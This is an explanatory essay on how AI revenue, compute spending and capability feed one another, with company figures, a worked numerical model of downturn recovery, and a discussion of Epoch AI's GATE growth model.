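# Feedback loops between AI revenue, capability gains and AI investment

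## How AI revenue, compute and capability feed one another

AI companies sell access to their models and spend the revenue, along with money from investors and lenders, on computing power to train better ones. Better models bring in more customers, and the cycle repeats. AI companies often call this a flywheel. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, calls it the "compute feedback loop", in which "better AI begets more revenue begets more compute begets better AI".

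The same loop could also work in reverse. If revenue is lower than expected, companies may buy less computing power, the next models may improve less, and revenue may fall short again. Some people expect this to end in an "AI winter" like those of the 1970s and 1980s, when funding for the field collapsed. Others expect a short pause that ends with the next good model.

### The four links

Customers pay for models by subscription or by use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from use-based fees paid by businesses (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of these businesses can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. AI companies usually quote revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue, such as last month's, scaled up to a full year. By August 2026, the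 combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was about $105 billion.

AI companies then spend the money on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centers. Only running models for customers brings in money straight away. According to Kahn, in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research on future models. About four-fifths of this combined spending went towards products that had not yet earned anything.

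Both more compute and better methods raise capability. Algorithmic progress is the development of methods that give the same capability from less compute. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, so a lab that doubles its chips and halves the compute its methods need has four times the effective compute. Capability can sometimes improve without new chips or a new model. *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, describes how better handling of memory and context raised one model's score on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much text. In a downturn, a company that cannot afford more chips can still improve its methods.

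Better models bring in customers unevenly, with jumps when they become good enough for a new use. OpenAI made about $28 million in 2022, when its models were still a niche product. ChatGPT and the stronger GPT-4 raised its annualised revenue to $1 billion in 2023. You and Bye see a similar jump after coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, became good enough for everyday work in late 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. A model that falls just short of such a threshold may earn little more than its predecessor, even if it scores much better on benchmarks.

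Competition further weakens this last link. Price cuts, such as OpenAI's 80% cut to one of its models in July 2026, pass part of the benefit of progress to customers. A lab can also lose revenue to a rival while the industry as a whole advances.

Two quantities describe how closely AI revenue, compute and capability are linked. Loop strength is the percentage by which AI revenue rises when 1% more compute leads to better models. A weak loop barely amplifies a shock. Lead time is the time between deciding to invest and having a product whose revenue can be observed. If it is long, companies must decide how much to build before they know what the last round of building has earned.

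### Who spends, and where the money comes from

OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable models. They rent most of their compute and depend heavily on outside finance, meaning money for investment that comes from lenders, shareholders or a parent company's other business rather than from AI revenue. In March 2026, OpenAI announced $122 billion of committed capital in a round that valued it at $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026). Its revenue was then $2 billion a month, so the round equalled about five years of revenue at that rate. Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank promised $110 billion of the total, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), and $35 billion of Amazon's share depended on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone.

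Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That month, the company filed to sell shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*). Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

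The hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, do most of the building. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had over $210 billion in capital spending (capex), which is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers, in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Older businesses pay for much of it. Based on figures in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), about three quarters of the $127.6 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in over the same period came from search and its other consumer services.

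The difference between how hyperscalers and smaller builders fund their spending has become less clear. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026), from the trade newsletter Global Data Center Hub, sharply distinguishes hyperscalers, which pay out of operating cash, from smaller builders, which need outside funding. But capital spending exceeded operating cash flow at Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. At Alphabet it came to 121% of operating cash flow, and the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026). A hyperscaler can still fall back on its older business if lenders turn away, but it would have to spend less than it does now.

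Neoclouds, newer companies that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out, have no such cushion. CoreWeave, one of the best known, plans $37–39 billion of capital spending in 2026 on revenue of about $13 billion, and in the third quarter it had $846 million of interest expense on $3.66 billion of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). It increasingly asks customers to pay in advance, and in November it ruled out new unsecured debt (loans with no particular asset behind them) for the time being, Dina (2026) reports in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*.

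### OpenAI's own account of the loop

OpenAI published figures for this loop in January 2026. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) described a flywheel of compute, research, products and revenue, and wrote that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute". Friar measured compute in gigawatts of data center electrical power and revenue at an annualised rate.

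| Year | Compute (gigawatts) | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | over $20 billion |

Compute grew 9.5-fold over the period and revenue about tenfold, so annual revenue stayed at roughly $10 billion per gigawatt. Three pairs of numbers cannot show which caused the other. Compute may have produced the revenue, or growing revenue may have persuaded investors to pay for the compute. Both may also have grown because of better methods and the spread of ChatGPT to new users.

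Loop strength is probably below the value of about 1 implied by treating the whole relationship as cause and effect. Part of the new compute served more customers with existing models, which raises revenue without raising capability, and the methods were improving throughout. Friar also argued that more compute would have brought faster adoption in those years. This is plausible for a company short of capacity, but it would stop being true once capacity exceeded demand.

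OpenAI has restated the loop several times since. The March announcement gave more weight to better methods and hardware, which lower the cost of serving each request. In September, *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) again described revenue from growing use as paying for the next generation of research and infrastructure. OpenAI was raising money for much of this period, so it had a strong incentive to describe a loop that speeds itself up. None of these accounts describes the loop running in reverse.

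### Four rules for how much to invest

How far a revenue shortfall spreads depends on how companies decide what to spend. A shortfall is revenue below what companies and investors had counted on, so it can occur even while revenue is growing. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion was 45% above the previous quarter's, and Mowshowitz still judged it "not good growth". Every model of the loop needs an investment rule, an assumption about what determines how much is invested in AI. The table lists four common rules, where *I* is a year's investment, *R* is AI revenue and *V* is the market value of the companies.

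| Investment rule | What sets spending | How a revenue shortfall acts |
|---|---|---|
| Path fixed in advance | A schedule, for instance *I* growing by a set percentage each year | It changes nothing until the companies can no longer find the cash. |
| Share of current revenue | *I* = *sR*, with *s* constant | It cuts spending at once and in the same proportion. |
| Expected future returns | Companies invest up to the point where they expect the last dollar to earn only its cost | It cuts spending only as far as it lowers forecasts of what new compute will earn. |
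| Market valuation | *I* = *vV*, with *v* constant | It cuts spending by as much as investors mark the companies down, which may be far more or far less than the shortfall. |

If revenue comes in 10% below plan, the effect on investment depends on how companies decide how much to invest. If they invest a fixed share of revenue, investment also comes in 10% below plan. If they invest in proportion to their market value and the shortfall lowers that value by 30%, investment falls by 30%. If they invest based on expected returns and a new model has just led them to expect demand to triple, investment may rise.

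OpenAI's documents show signs of all four rules. Friar wrote in January that compute requires commitments "made years in advance", which sounds like a fixed path, and that revenue funds the next round, which sounds like a share of revenue. She added in the same essay that the company releases capital in tranches, "against real demand signals". By September the test was whether "the returns justify the capital committed". The March fundraising depended on what investors thought the company was worth. In July OpenAI listed progress in model capability, along with revenue and customer commitments, as evidence behind its investment decisions. A company that really decides this way could keep spending through a weak year if its models were improving fast.

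According to Kahn, Anthropic has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud compute in the coming years and must pay for much of it even if its customers use little. While such contracts are binding and the buyer can pay, spending follows a nearly fixed path. Expected returns and market valuation matter most for contracts that companies have not yet signed.

### Four events that people confuse

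Headlines about an AI slump may refer to falling share prices, slower growth in spending, falling spending, or slower capability progress. Any of these can happen without the others.

In late October 2026, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day, losing about $500 billion of market value in the worst trading day in the company's history (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The company had just announced record capital spending. It kept its plan for the year at $195–205 billion and said that it expected a significant increase in 2027. Share prices can affect spending when a company is selling stock to pay for chips, but the effect takes time and may never come.

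Growth in spending can slow while spending keeps rising. The same week, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Its spending still rose from the previous quarter, as did spending at Amazon, Google and Meta.

Even if spending falls, AI progress need not slow immediately. A company that buys half as many chips as last year still ends the year with more than it had, as long as it buys more than it retires, and Google expects its servers to last six years. The writer Benjamin Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of compute usually falls by around 30% a year. At that rate, a budget that is 30% smaller buys as much compute as the year before. But prices do not always fall, and Todd also notes a 30% rise within four months.

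Detecting a slowdown in capability progress requires measures that do not involve money. The measures Todd follows include an Epoch AI index that combines 37 benchmarks and the "time horizon" from the testing organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Revenue is a poor substitute because, as You and Bye argue, it would almost certainly keep growing for a while if models stopped improving tomorrow, as more people adopted existing models.

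### Telling a dip from a winter

A temporary dip is when AI investment falls below the level companies had planned and recovers within about two years. Plans published before the fall are a fairer baseline than the earlier growth rate, since nobody could expect spending to grow by 84% a year for long. The dip ends when spending reaches the level planned for the year in which it fell. Fitzgerald thinks the four hyperscalers will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, up from $720–740 billion in 2026. If they planned to spend $1 trillion in 2027, spent $700 billion instead, and reached $1 trillion in 2029, that would be a temporary dip.

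An AI winter is a fall in AI investment that lasts several years, during which research funding and staff also shrink. A workable minimum is three years below the level before the fall. In the same example, spending would have to stay below its 2026 level through 2029, while the labs cut their research budgets and employed fewer researchers. Without the research condition, the term would also cover a glut of data centers, in which construction stops for years but research continues.

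Many outcomes would be neither. For example, spending could settle at $700 billion a year for a decade while the labs kept hiring. That would badly disappoint investors, but it would not resemble the AI winters of the 1970s and 1980s.

The choice of what to count can also change the conclusion. Adding the labs' rental bills to the hyperscalers' capital spending counts many of the same chips twice. Company totals also include spending outside AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business, so a cut elsewhere in the company could look like a cut in AI investment.

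## A small model of the loop, worked with numbers

The model below uses a few equations to show why recovery from the same cut in AI investment could take months or years. It is an original illustration with assumed numbers, not a forecast or a description of any particular company. In the model, the speed of recovery depends mostly on whether AI methods would keep improving if companies bought much less compute.

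### The equations

Revenue depends on effective compute:

*R = a(AK)^e*

Here *R* is the industry's annual revenue, *K* is its stock of compute, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *a* is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent *e* is the percentage by which revenue rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If *e* is 0.4, doubling effective compute raises revenue by about 32%.

Companies invest *m* times their current revenue, where *m* can be above 1 if outside finance adds to what customers pay. For example, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, Anthropic's "optimistic" projections in December 2025 showed a loss for that year of $5.2 billion, before interest, tax and depreciation, on $4.5 billion of revenue. The projected costs were more than twice the revenue, though not all of them were for compute.

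The price of compute, *p*, falls at rate *h*, and existing compute wears out or becomes obsolete at rate *d*. Each year's money buys *mR/p* of new compute, so the stock changes like this:

*growth rate of K = mR/(pK) − d*

All the rates are continuous, which makes them easy to add. A rate of *g* multiplies a quantity by exp(*g*) over a year, so a rate of 1.10 triples it and a rate of 0.41 increases it by 50%.

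Compute can grow steadily only if yearly purchases grow exactly as fast as the stock. Purchases grow for two reasons. Revenue rises at the rate *e(gA + g)*, where *gA* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and *g* that of compute, and cheaper chips add *h*. Steady growth therefore requires *g = e(gA + g) + h*, which rearranges to

*g = (e·gA + h)/(1 − e)*

Dividing by 1 − *e* captures the feedback. Without the feedback, better methods and cheaper chips would make compute grow at the rate *e·gA + h*. But the extra compute earns extra revenue, which buys still more compute. With *e* at 0.4, this multiplies the growth rate by 1.67.

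Neither *m* nor *d* appears in the formula. If investors permanently double *m*, the industry has more compute at every later date, but after a temporary burst of growth, compute grows no faster than before. Similarly, in the growth model in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), which follows the tradition of the economist Robert Solow, saving and research intensity mainly set the economy's long-run level, while population growth ultimately drives its growth rate.

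### Choosing the numbers

Company accounts give only rough guidance on *e*, so 0.4 is an assumption. There is more evidence on the other numbers, although people dispute most of it.

For algorithmic progress, the model uses *gA* = 1.10, a threefold gain each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold from the falling price of running benchmarks, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI makes a higher best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

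The model sets *h* at 0.3, so the cost of a given amount of compute falls 26% a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, or *h* = 0.26. Todd usually uses a price fall of around 30% a year, or *h* = 0.36.

A value of 0.25 for *d* gives compute an average life of four years. Amazon moved its servers from a three-year to a four-year depreciation schedule in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), and Google assumes six years. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, uses one to three years. Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, accuses the large technology companies of stretching these schedules to inflate their reported profits. According to Fortune (2025), he expects them to understate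 depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, though the research firm Alpine Macro thinks such fears are overstated.

### Case one: independent progress

Suppose first that algorithmic efficiency triples every year regardless of how much AI companies spend, perhaps because academics keep publishing better methods and engineers keep finding ways to run existing machines more efficiently. The growth rate of compute is then (0.4 × 1.10 + 0.3)/0.6 = 1.23, or about 3.4-fold a year. Revenue grows at 0.4 × (1.10 + 1.23) = 0.93, or about 2.5-fold a year.

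Actual growth has been in this range. Epoch AI's article on frontier labs estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year through 2025 and that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The capacity added each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's chip data.

Suppose a shortage of electricity leaves the industry with 10% less compute than it would otherwise have had. Revenue is only about 4% lower, because *e* is well below 1 and the methods are no worse. Companies therefore buy almost as much new compute as before. Because they add it to a smaller stock, the stock grows faster in percentage terms than it did before the shortage, and the gap shrinks.

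A small gap closes at a rate of (1 − loop strength) × (*g* + *d*). Loop strength here equals *e*, so the rate is 0.6 × 1.48 = 0.89 a year, and half the gap is gone after about nine months. The recovery doesn't require anyone to regain confidence, because *m* never changed.

### Case two: compute-driven progress

Methods may also improve because companies keep buying compute. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, against 10% for final training runs. Suppose that this is the only source of progress, and that algorithmic efficiency rises by 0.89% whenever compute rises by 1%:

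*A = bK^0.89*

This form is common. For example, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives the same kind of proportional link. The exponent is the ratio of the two growth rates in the first case, 1.10 / 1.23, or about 0.89, which keeps the boom the same. This value is plausible, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which gives a ratio of about 1.

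An extra 1% of compute now raises revenue both directly and through better methods. Loop strength is 0.4 × (1 + 0.89) = 0.76. Compute grows at a rate of *h*/(1 − 0.76) = 1.23, which is 3.4-fold a year, as before, and revenue again grows 2.5-fold. The falling price of chips is the only outside source of growth, and the loop multiplies its effect about fourfold. If chip prices stopped falling, growth would eventually fade, whereas with independent progress compute would still double every year.

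The same electricity shortage now does more harm, because with 10% less compute the industry also has worse methods than it would have had. Revenue is nearly 8% lower. Purchases fall almost in proportion to the stock of compute, so the stock grows only slightly faster than before. The gap closes at a rate of 0.24 × 1.48 = 0.36 a year, and half of it remains after about 23 months.

### The threshold at a loop strength of 1

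If loop strength is 1, a 10% shortage of compute lowers revenue by 10%, and therefore purchases by 10%. Compute then grows at the same percentage rate as it would have without the shortage, so the 10% gap never closes. If loop strength is above 1, purchases fall by a larger percentage than the stock of compute did, and the gap widens. The table shows the effect of a 10% shortage of compute in the middle of the same boom.

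| Loop strength | Gap after one year | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4% | 2% |
| 0.76 | 7% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 15% | 36% |

When the gap widens, compute falls further and further behind the path it would have taken, without necessarily shrinking. Once loop strength reaches 1, growth on that path keeps speeding up instead of settling at a steady rate. At a loop strength of 1.2, compute in the model becomes infinite in under two and a half years. Long before then, the industry would run short of power, chips or customers, and loop strength would drop.

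Cunningham and colleagues find the same threshold in a much more general model. They treat each feedback loop as a chain of elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength, then add the strengths of all the loops. If the total is above 1, AI progress accelerates without further growth in outside inputs such as human labour. If economic output in their model is taken as the revenue of a single AI company, the compute-driven case contains two of their loops. One runs from revenue to training compute and back and has a strength of 0.4. The other runs through compute for experiments and has a strength of 0.4 × 0.89 = 0.36, which brings the total to 0.76.

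### When financiers pull back

The electricity shortage did not change investors' behaviour, but a loss of confidence would, and this would lower *m*. Suppose lenders and shareholders lose confidence and *m* falls by two thirds overnight.

Before the cut, companies were buying new compute equal to 148% of their stock each year. Afterwards they buy 49%. Since 25% of the stock wears out each year, compute still grows, but by about 28% a year instead of 3.4-fold. The stock would shrink only if investment fell by more than 83%.

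With independent progress, revenue growth slows to 0.4 × (1.10 + 0.24) = 0.54, or about 1.7-fold a year. With compute-driven progress, it slows to 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.18, or about 1.2-fold. After the same cut, customers would see models still improving quickly in the first case but almost stalled in the second.

This difference determines when financiers return. Suppose they return as soon as revenue is growing by at least 50% a year. With independent progress, growth never fell below that rate, so they return at once. With compute-driven progress, they wait two and a quarter years, because revenue growth starts at 20% and recovers only gradually as chips get cheaper and revenue catches up with the cost of the stock. If financiers judge by revenue growth over the past twelve months, as people reading company accounts often do, the wait is about two and three quarter years.

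When they return after two and a quarter years, revenue has roughly doubled, but on its old path it would have grown eightfold. Compute is at 15% of the level it would have reached. With *m* restored, revenue at first grows almost fivefold a year, faster than in the original boom, but most of the shortfall takes years to make up.

The result depends on what financiers demand. If they waited until revenue was doubling every year, the wait would be a little over a year with independent progress and about five and a half years with compute-driven progress.

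| | Independent progress | Compute-driven progress |
|---|---|---|
| Loop strength | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| Compute growth in the boom | 3.4-fold a year | 3.4-fold a year |
| Revenue growth in the boom | 2.5-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year |
| Half of a small gap closes in | 9 months | 23 months |
| Revenue growth just after the cut | 1.7-fold a year | 1.2-fold a year |
| Wait until revenue grows 50% a year | none | 2¼ years |
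| Wait until revenue doubles each year | just over 1 year | 5½ years |
| Spending regains its old level if *m* stays low | after 20 months | after just over 3 years |

In the last row, financiers never return. Growth still eventually recovers to its old rate, because that rate does not depend on *m*, but revenue stays permanently behind its old path. The delay is about nine months with independent progress and more than three and a half years with compute-driven progress. In the compute-driven case, spending also stays below its pre-cut level for just over three years. That would meet the investment half of the definition of an AI winter. The model does not include the other half, a shrinking research workforce.

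If the financiers return after two and a quarter years, spending immediately exceeds the level planned for the year of the cut. The episode would be slightly too long to count as a temporary dip and too short to count as a winter.

Shorter chip lives would make a deep cut worse. If chips lasted two years on average instead of four, compute would grow by only 8% a year after the same cut. Revenue would still grow 1.6-fold a year with independent progress, but only 6% a year with compute-driven progress. But recovery from a small shock would be slightly quicker, because an industry that replaces its chips more often corrects a shortage sooner.

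### Why data from the boom cannot settle it

During the boom, both versions of the model produce the same figures for compute, revenue and algorithmic efficiency every year. An analyst who compared revenue growth with compute growth would get a ratio of 0.76 in either version. That ratio is the correct loop strength if progress is compute-driven, but nearly double the correct value if progress is independent of compute.

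OpenAI's record has the same weakness even if we measure compute by computing power instead of gigawatts. Epoch AI's article on frontier labs implies that computing power grew 17-fold from 2023 to 2025, while revenue grew tenfold. The ratio of revenue's logarithmic growth rate to that of computing power is 0.8, which fits either case.

More precise estimates of algorithmic progress would not help much either. Suppose Ho is right and methods improve tenfold a year. To produce the same boom, *e* would then have to be about 0.26. With independent progress, half of a small gap would close in under eight months, a little faster than before. With compute-driven progress, loop strength would still be 0.76 and the half-life still 23 months. The two recoveries differ because of the source of the progress, and faster progress only widens the difference.

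We could tell them apart if compute growth changed for reasons unrelated to methods or demand. Epoch AI's chip data show that annual growth in new capacity slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024. But the range of estimates for algorithmic progress, twofold to fiftyfold, is too wide for anyone to detect whether it slowed in response. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had too little data to test whether the rate of progress depends on the scale of compute, and assumed that it does not.

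### Would methods keep improving without the money?

Experiments can avoid this problem because researchers can hold compute fixed and change only the method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) does this with small language models, comparing Transformers, the design behind today's models, with the older LSTM networks. By Ho's account of the results, the Transformer's advantage grew with training compute, from 6.3-fold at 10^15 arithmetic operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16.

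Extrapolating to the scale of leading models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct to two such changes: the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Much of the apparent stream of new ideas may therefore have been two old ideas whose benefits grew with compute. The research organisation Forethought infers in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without more compute.

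This is the best evidence for the compute-driven case. If 88% of algorithmic progress in the model depended on compute, half of a small gap would take about 20 months to close, nearly the 23 months it takes when all progress depends on compute. But the conclusion extrapolates from experiments that used at most 10^18 operations to models trained with 100,000 times as many. Gundlach and colleagues also left out the training that follows the initial phase, where much recent progress has taken place.

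Ho accepts that scale matters but also credits better training data, noting that capabilities improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. That observation fits the independent case better. But such progress might not survive a bust, because good data are expensive. Ho points out that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. The independent case requires progress to continue without AI companies' money, not just without extra chips. Chinese laboratories, universities and volunteers working on open models would supply some of that progress, but it is unclear how much, since many of them also learn from the output of the most expensive models.

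Research is becoming more compute-intensive. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their use of coding agents, valued at list prices, roughly every month. A laboratory that works this way would lose more from a cut in compute than one that depends mainly on people's ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues accept the experimental findings but also raise a more hopeful argument. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because that was what attracted funding. While compute was growing fast, the industry had little reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount, but a shortage would give it a strong reason to do so. If so, some progress that seems to depend on growing compute in a boom would be replaced in a bust by progress that doesn't. The argument is plausible, and academic researchers already work under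 such limits, but changing direction would take time, and progress would probably still be poor in the first months of a downturn.

The truth probably lies between the two cases. If half of algorithmic progress came from compute and half from elsewhere, loop strength would be 0.58 and a small gap would halve in about 13 months. After a two-thirds cut in *m*, revenue would initially grow 1.4-fold a year, and financiers who wanted 50% growth would wait only about four months. The wait rises steeply as the compute-driven share approaches 100%, so even modest progress from other sources shortens the downturn considerably.

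### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out debt, so its companies can cut spending by two thirds and carry on. A neocloud that did the same would still owe interest on the money it borrowed to buy last year's chips. Interest comes out of the same revenue that would pay for new compute, so a fall in revenue can cut investment by much more than a constant *m* implies. A company that cannot pay may go bankrupt. Its chips would still work, and a rival might buy them cheaply, which would limit the loss of compute but not the lenders' losses.

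The equations above also have no delays. A dollar of revenue immediately buys compute, produces a better model and earns more money. In reality, lead times let companies keep building for years based on old expectations, so spending can overshoot in a way that the equations don't allow.

This model represents beliefs only as a number, *m*, that is changed by hand. In reality, financiers look at AI models as well as accounts, so an impressive new AI model could raise *m* before it earns anything. This would help most with independent progress, because impressive AI models would keep arriving during the downturn. With compute-driven progress, a cut in *m* would lead to disappointing AI models, which would lower *m* further.

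Slow adoption would soften the effect of a cut in the first year, but it would also hide the damage to the next generation of models. Financiers who relied on a 50% growth rule might come back too early, or leave only after the models had stalled.

The model uses one stock of compute for everything, but a lab has to divide its chips between research and customers. When money is short, it can move chips from experiments to paying users. Revenue then falls less than the model predicts, but later progress is slower. With independent progress, a lab can survive a bad year this way and lose little, but with compute-driven progress it gives up research that its later growth depends on.

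Prices would also fall unevenly. Chip rental prices rose in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus. Prices that rise in a boom and fall in a slump stabilise the loop. If investment fell by two thirds and the price of compute halved as a result, companies would buy only a third less compute. Chip sellers and data center owners would bear the loss, and some of them also invest in the labs.

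AI systems now do part of the research that improves them, which adds another loop. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this loop alone would sustain an acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made research about 15% more productive. They estimate about 9% per point from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain, but they think the survey very likely overstates the gain. If the 9% estimate is taken at face value, the research loop has a strength of about 0.6. Adding even the weaker of the two revenue loops (0.4) would bring the total close to 1, and shocks would fade very slowly. A smaller and more believable gain from AI research would leave the total well below the threshold of 1.

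## Growth models in which investment follows AI's returns

In the small model, financiers lost confidence only because someone changed a number by hand. Economists and AI forecasters have built larger models, some in which a decision-maker sets investment by weighing future returns, and others in which investment rises with output or follows a preset schedule. As published, none of these models can produce a bust from a revenue shortfall, though small changes would bring some of them close to doing so.

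### GATE and its planner

The most detailed of these growth models is GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which Epoch AI released in 2025. GATE is an integrated assessment model, a type that climate economists use to study a physical process and the economy together. Epoch AI describes a feedback loop that runs through the whole economy, in which AI takes over tasks from people and the extra output funds more investment in AI.

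The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), splits this loop into three modules. The AI development module turns money into effective compute. The money can buy chips, research on better chips, or research on better methods. Better methods improve every chip already installed, while better chip designs help only new purchases. About 30% of the compute stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Methods improve according to this equation:

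*growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ*

Here *S* is the efficiency of the methods, *I* is research spending and *θ* is a constant. If *φ* is positive, progress gets harder as the methods get better. The exponent *λ* is the percentage by which progress speeds up when spending rises by 1%. If *λ* is 0.5, for example, cutting the research budget by three quarters would halve the rate of progress.

GATE uses an equation of the same form for chips, so how fast they get cheaper also depends on investment. A deep cut in investment would therefore slow progress in both chips and methods. In the small model's compute-driven case, by contrast, chips kept getting cheaper whatever AI companies spent, and this eventually brought growth back.

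GATE's automation module links effective compute to the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do. Once automation begins, each tenfold increase in effective compute raises that share by the same amount until AI can do every task. If AI could do 10% of tasks at the start and needed 100,000 times more effective compute to do them all, each tenfold increase would add 18 percentage points. Training is also continuous, with no separate model releases. GATE therefore doesn't include disappointing launches or new models that fall just short of a threshold of usefulness.

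The macroeconomic module combines human work, AI work and capital into world output. Tasks depend on one another, so the tasks AI cannot do hold back the rest. An imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, chips, the two kinds of research, and other capital such as factories. The planner tries to maximize the value of consumption over all future years for a representative household, which stands for everyone. Consumption counts for less the later it comes, and an extra dollar is worth less to a richer household.

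GATE applies the "expected future returns" rule from the list of investment rules to the whole world. It has no AI companies, lenders or share prices, and its current version cannot calculate prices, wages or interest rates. Nobody can withdraw outside finance, because the planner controls everything the world produces. The closest equivalent to a revenue shortfall would be AI that automates fewer tasks than the planner expected.

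### The cost of building quickly

The planner cannot build unlimited compute at the going price. Suppose *x* is the amount of new compute in a year as a share of the existing stock. GATE's adjustment costs multiply the average price of that new compute by

*[(1 + cx)^χ − 1] / (χcx)*

where *c* and *χ* set how steeply costs rise. Epoch considers values of *χ* above 2. To see the effect, take *c* = 1 and *χ* = 3 as an illustration. An industry that buys as much compute in a year as it already has then pays 2.3 times the basic price. If it buys three times as much as it already has, it pays 7 times the basic price, so tripling its purchases makes the bill nine times larger.

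The same formula also makes downturns milder. If that industry halved its purchases from 100% to 50% of its stock, the price of the last unit bought would fall by 44%. Because compute gets cheaper as purchases fall, a planner who had become slightly more pessimistic would cut purchases less than if the price were fixed.

But GATE represents slow construction only as a higher price. Its technical paper justifies the steep costs partly on the grounds that a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production. In the equations, however, new compute arrives at once, so the planner never receives chips ordered two years earlier under more optimistic assumptions.

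### Why the planner would spend $25 trillion

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with GATE's default settings, the model's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. That is 24% of world output and more than thirty times the $720–740 billion that the four largest hyperscalers are on course to spend in 2026.

The result follows from the economic value of automation. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do much of that work. Reaching full automation even a year or two sooner could be worth tens of trillions of dollars. GATE also projects large gains long before full automation. In its default simulation, the world economy can grow by more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks.

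Potlogea and Ho, who helped to build GATE, doubt some of its results. They call the simulated growth rate of 23% for 2027 extremely unlikely, and say they don't know exactly why the planner would invest so much more than people actually do. They tried two changes. The first made research look less rewarding, since a company captures only part of the benefit of its discoveries, but this barely changed investment in 2025. The second gave the planner even odds that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks. With both changes, investment fell to around 15% of world output, or roughly $16 trillion.

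They also suggest that investors may fear regulation or special taxes, doubt that robots will become cheap, or follow one another. They still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. Epoch AI warns that GATE's outputs are not Epoch's own forecasts and that the numbers are much less reliable than the broad patterns.

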